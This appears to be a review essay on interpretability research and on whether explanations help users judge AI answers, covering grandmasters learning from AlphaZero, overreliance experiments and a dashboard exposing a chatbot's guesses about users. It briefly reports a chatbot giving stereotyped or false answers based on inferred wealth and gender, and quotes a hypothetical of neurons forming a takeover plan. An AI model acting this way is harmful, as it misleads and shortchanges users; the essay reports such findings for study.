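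In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations from a given position, and the researchers looked for directions in its activations that separated the ones it chose from the ones it rejected.

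The researchers kept only directions that were absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples, because people probably couldn't learn a concept that a second network couldn't. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, all four did better on a new set.

This is a small experiment, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Still, it is striking that players this strong had something to learn from a program's activations. They learned the concepts from examples, without a definition, much as a child learns the word "dog". But chess makes the task easier, because researchers can check the players' answers against AlphaZero's moves, which are reliable. They have no similar answer key for most of what a language model does.

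### Are networks too complex to describe?

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of interacting parts. They see no reason to expect that a terabyte-sized model can be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level concepts, and go into more detail only where that helps.

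According to figures from inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. A person reading one neuron label per second would take more than three days to read the labels for that token.

A possible reply is Cammarata's view that understanding gets easier as it accumulates, as in a crossword, where each solved word limits what the others can be. Larger models also seem to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, though he calls the most optimistic version of this idea highly speculative. Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents to write their descriptions, so people wouldn't have to read every label, but they would have to trust an agent's summary.

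A more modest reply is that most questions concern only part of the network. A single behaviour may have a short description even if the whole model does not. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they use neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours.

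Short descriptions of a network's parts don't guarantee that the parts are harmless together. Nanda's example, in Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. If he is even roughly right, nobody can use neuron labels to certify that a model is safe.

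Hendrycks and Hiscott are persuasive about complete explanations, but their own proposal also depends on good names. The directions for race and evaluation awareness described earlier are high-level patterns of the kind they prefer. Researchers still have to check that such a direction represents what its name suggests, as Karvonen and Marks did when they tested their race direction on college names.

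### Do other researchers use the findings?

A precise vocabulary may still interest only the people who invented it. Mosbach and colleagues looked into this in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers, starting with everything published between 2018 and 2023 at two leading conferences on language processing. They also surveyed 138 researchers and read 556 papers to see how those papers used earlier work on interpretability and analysis.

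Researchers in other areas often cited interpretability research. Those surveyed considered it important for progress and said they relied on its findings and terminology. Many new methods were based on its findings. Although the most influential papers from outside the field cited findings about how models work, those findings hadn't driven the research.

Citations and surveys are limited evidence, because researchers can cite a finding out of politeness, and people who value interpretability may be more willing to answer questions about it. Reading the papers is a better check, because it separates passing citations from methods built on a finding. The study's conference papers also predate most of the work on sparse autoencoders and automatic labels, so the study can't show whether researchers elsewhere have found those newer terms useful.

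## Explanations for the people who use a model

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash mostly wants to know whether to believe the answer. Supporters of interpretability often say that an explanation helps people decide this, and several large experiments since 2018 have tested that claim.

### Trust that a model has earned

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude of the person using it, so a person can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) calls trust warranted when it rests on the system's trustworthiness, and says this trust can come from the model's reasoning or its behaviour. The fox detector's owner might trust it after learning that it looks at ears, or after seeing it succeed on photographs from many cameras.

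A useful explanation leads people to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A user who accepts them all is right 80 times. If an explanation leads the user to correct 10 of the 20 errors but also to replace 4 right answers with wrong ones, the user is right 86 times, so the explanation has helped. If the user instead corrects 3 errors and replaces 5 right answers, the user is right only 78 times, which is worse than accepting everything.

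In general, if the model is right a fraction a of the time, and the user corrects a fraction c of its errors and spoils a fraction s of its right answers, then

Accuracy of the pair = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

A user who overrides some of a model's answers will be right more often than one who accepts them all only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the user changes to wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, c must be more than four times s. If it is right 98% of the time, c must be more than 49 times s.

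Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. It was 50% in the first case above and 85% in the second. A user can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one, so *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures both how often people correctly judge whether an answer is right and how often their feedback leads the model to fix an error.

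### A price model with its workings on show

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with a model's help. The model simply added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. Some got a version with two features and others a version with eight. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded price, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

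The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. Those given a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although on average they would all have done better by copying the model.

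The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. People who had seen how the model worked stayed closer to this prediction than people who hadn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they were introduced to the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates. People who saw the model's workings did about as well as the others when they were warned, but again did worse when they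 weren't.

These are large experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, but they cover one simple model and people with no special knowledge of property. They show that a readable model doesn't make an ordinary user notice a bad prediction, but they don't refute Rudin's argument for readable models, since a critic who studies the formula can still find its faults.

### Explanations against a confidence score

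Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the model would therefore have raised their accuracy.

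Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Everyone who had help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually the words that had most influenced the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

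On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks, and the confidence score is a simple baseline that requires no interpretability research.

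The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. The explanation helped on book reviews even when the answer was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those errors.

The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the model's doubtful answers, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't significantly improve. They may have known to doubt the model without knowing the right answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that likewise found no significant difference between decisions made with and without explanations.

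### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who overrely on AI are choosing to save effort. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time.

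The explanation was a line showing the AI's path through the maze. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall. The line made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. Following the line to see whether it crosses a wall is quicker than solving a maze that large. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation.

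The researchers then made the error more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In another study, 114 people relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The maze studies are the clearest evidence that explanations can work, and they also suggest why other explanations fail. A line through the maze lets people check the answer itself. Highlighted words in a beer review show what influenced the model, but the user still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. The mazes were also an easy test, because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake, while a wrong argument about medicine may contain no mistake that a patient can see.

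Asking people which explanation they like is a poor substitute for these tests. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that made people think before they could accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. This reduced overreliance, but people also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least.

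### Explanations that language models write

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that these explanations give reasons why the answer is supposed to be right, but may not describe how the model reached it. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional language model called Theta.

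Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the maze results, because a user can open a link and check the answer. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

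Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that people couldn't check themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25 people:

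| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Because half of the answers were right, the rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns. The chain of thought and the argument for the answer made people accept more right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. Arguments on both sides raised the acceptance of right answers by 7 points and the rejection of wrong ones by 6, while the summary raised them by 4 and 1.

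Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing both sides really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They may be right, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 47% and 53% could easily be chance. They also say that chains of thought and one-sided arguments increase "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But the group with no explanation did worst on that measure, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the chain of thought and 43.9% for the argument in favour.

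*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation, and by 3.8 when it came in separate parts. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

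People's habits when using a chatbot may also affect how much it misleads them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a chatbot's responses. People who were less misled tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after checking the response, while those who were more misled kept returning to the chatbot's responses. This is only a correlation, and people who know more about a subject may be harder to mislead and also need the chatbot less.

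### A dashboard for a chatbot's guesses

All these language model explanations are text that a model generated. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead showed users information read from a chatbot's activations. They searched LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, for internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and wealth.

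The researchers had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user belonged to a known group, such as older adults. After the user's last message, they added "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained probes to identify the user's group from the activations at the last word. The best probes identified the right group in 94% to 98% of conversations not used in training, depending on the trait.

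To check whether the model uses these guesses, Chen and colleagues also steered it. They trained a second set of probes on the user's messages and used the directions from these probes to push the activations towards opposite groups, such as male and female. For each trait they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the groups for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers set the user's wealth to low, the chatbot said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the steering.

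The dashboard appears beside the chat and shows each guess with a confidence percentage. If it shows "female", a user can set the gender to male and ask for a new answer. Nineteen people used it to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They also used an ordinary chat window and a version of the dashboard without controls.

After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported 78% of the time. A dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have scored higher, at about 86% (assuming nobody was over 64), because all the participants were adults with degrees and 11 of the 19 were women. The researchers didn't ask participants about their wealth, so they couldn't check that guess. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

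The chatbot's guess about a user can be wrong and still accurately explain the chatbot's behaviour. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour, often by changing a setting to see what happened. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his wealth to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male, and one woman who got better answers this way said it made her sad.

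Participants liked the dashboard. They rated their wish to see the guesses at 6.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. One said, "I never thought that the chatbot would have a model of you". Five found the guesses uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy, some because of targeted advertising.

Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right. That trust may not be warranted, because a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give bad exercise advice. Participants who lost trust after finding stereotypes had a better reason. However, the controls push the model towards complete certainty about a trait, so they may exaggerate how much the trait affects ordinary conversations, as steering did in Ahsan and Wallace's study of medical records.

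### Different people need different explanations

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tool that recommends treatments. A doctor has to compare its advice with clinical experience and justify the decision to the patient. The patient wants to know whether the advice is sound and may have to explain it to family. The developer wants to know where the tool fails and how to improve it. Yet researchers often design explanations for a vague "end user", or for nobody in particular, and the result tends to suit the people who build models.

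Suresh and colleagues also object to sorting people only by job or expertise. Some schemes would call both the doctor and the patient "consumers" of the model. They suggest asking what a person knows from theory, using tools and experience, and whether that knowledge concerns machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider setting. A patient may know no pharmacology but remember a bad reaction to a drug. An explanation that names the drugs the tool considered would let the patient use that memory, while a list of weights would not.

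In the apartment study, the same explanation suited one audience and failed another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design their test apartments. Showing participants the same formula made them less likely to notice this fault, because they needed a warning about the particular apartment they were evaluating.

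People affected by a decision, such as borrowers who are refused a loan, need to find mistakes in the data or learn what would change the result, whatever the law requires the lender to disclose. They never get to accept or reject the model's answer, so overreliance isn't the problem. A better test of an explanation for borrowers would be whether they find a mistake that researchers have planted in their files.

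### What the experiments leave out

The largest gap in the evidence is whether explanations drawn from inside a modern model help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's real workings, but the model was a sum that fits on one screen. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard from a chatbot's activations, but they didn't measure whether people became better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They also compared the dashboard only with an ordinary chat window, not with a chatbot that states its guesses about the user. Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations from a model's internals in a survey, but they asked people to judge a whole classifier, not single answers. Grandmasters have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, but they are experts who had time to study.

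*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that popular products often hide the intermediate steps of a model's written reasoning, so ordinary users have no established way of checking them. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) points out that studies of reliance on language models mostly use questions with one right answer, while many everyday decisions depend on what a person wants. Measures based on the share of right answers don't apply to a decision like choosing a career.

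The models in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong, because people who trust a nearly perfect model are seldom misled. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a user who checks every explanation will mostly be checking explanations of correct answers.

An explanation from the model's internals might therefore be most useful as an occasional warning, like the one about the bathrooms. A probe could flag the few answers a user should check. To test this, researchers could show the model's answers to three groups of users, one with a probe's warnings, one with the model's confidence scores and one with neither, then count how many wrong answers each group corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.
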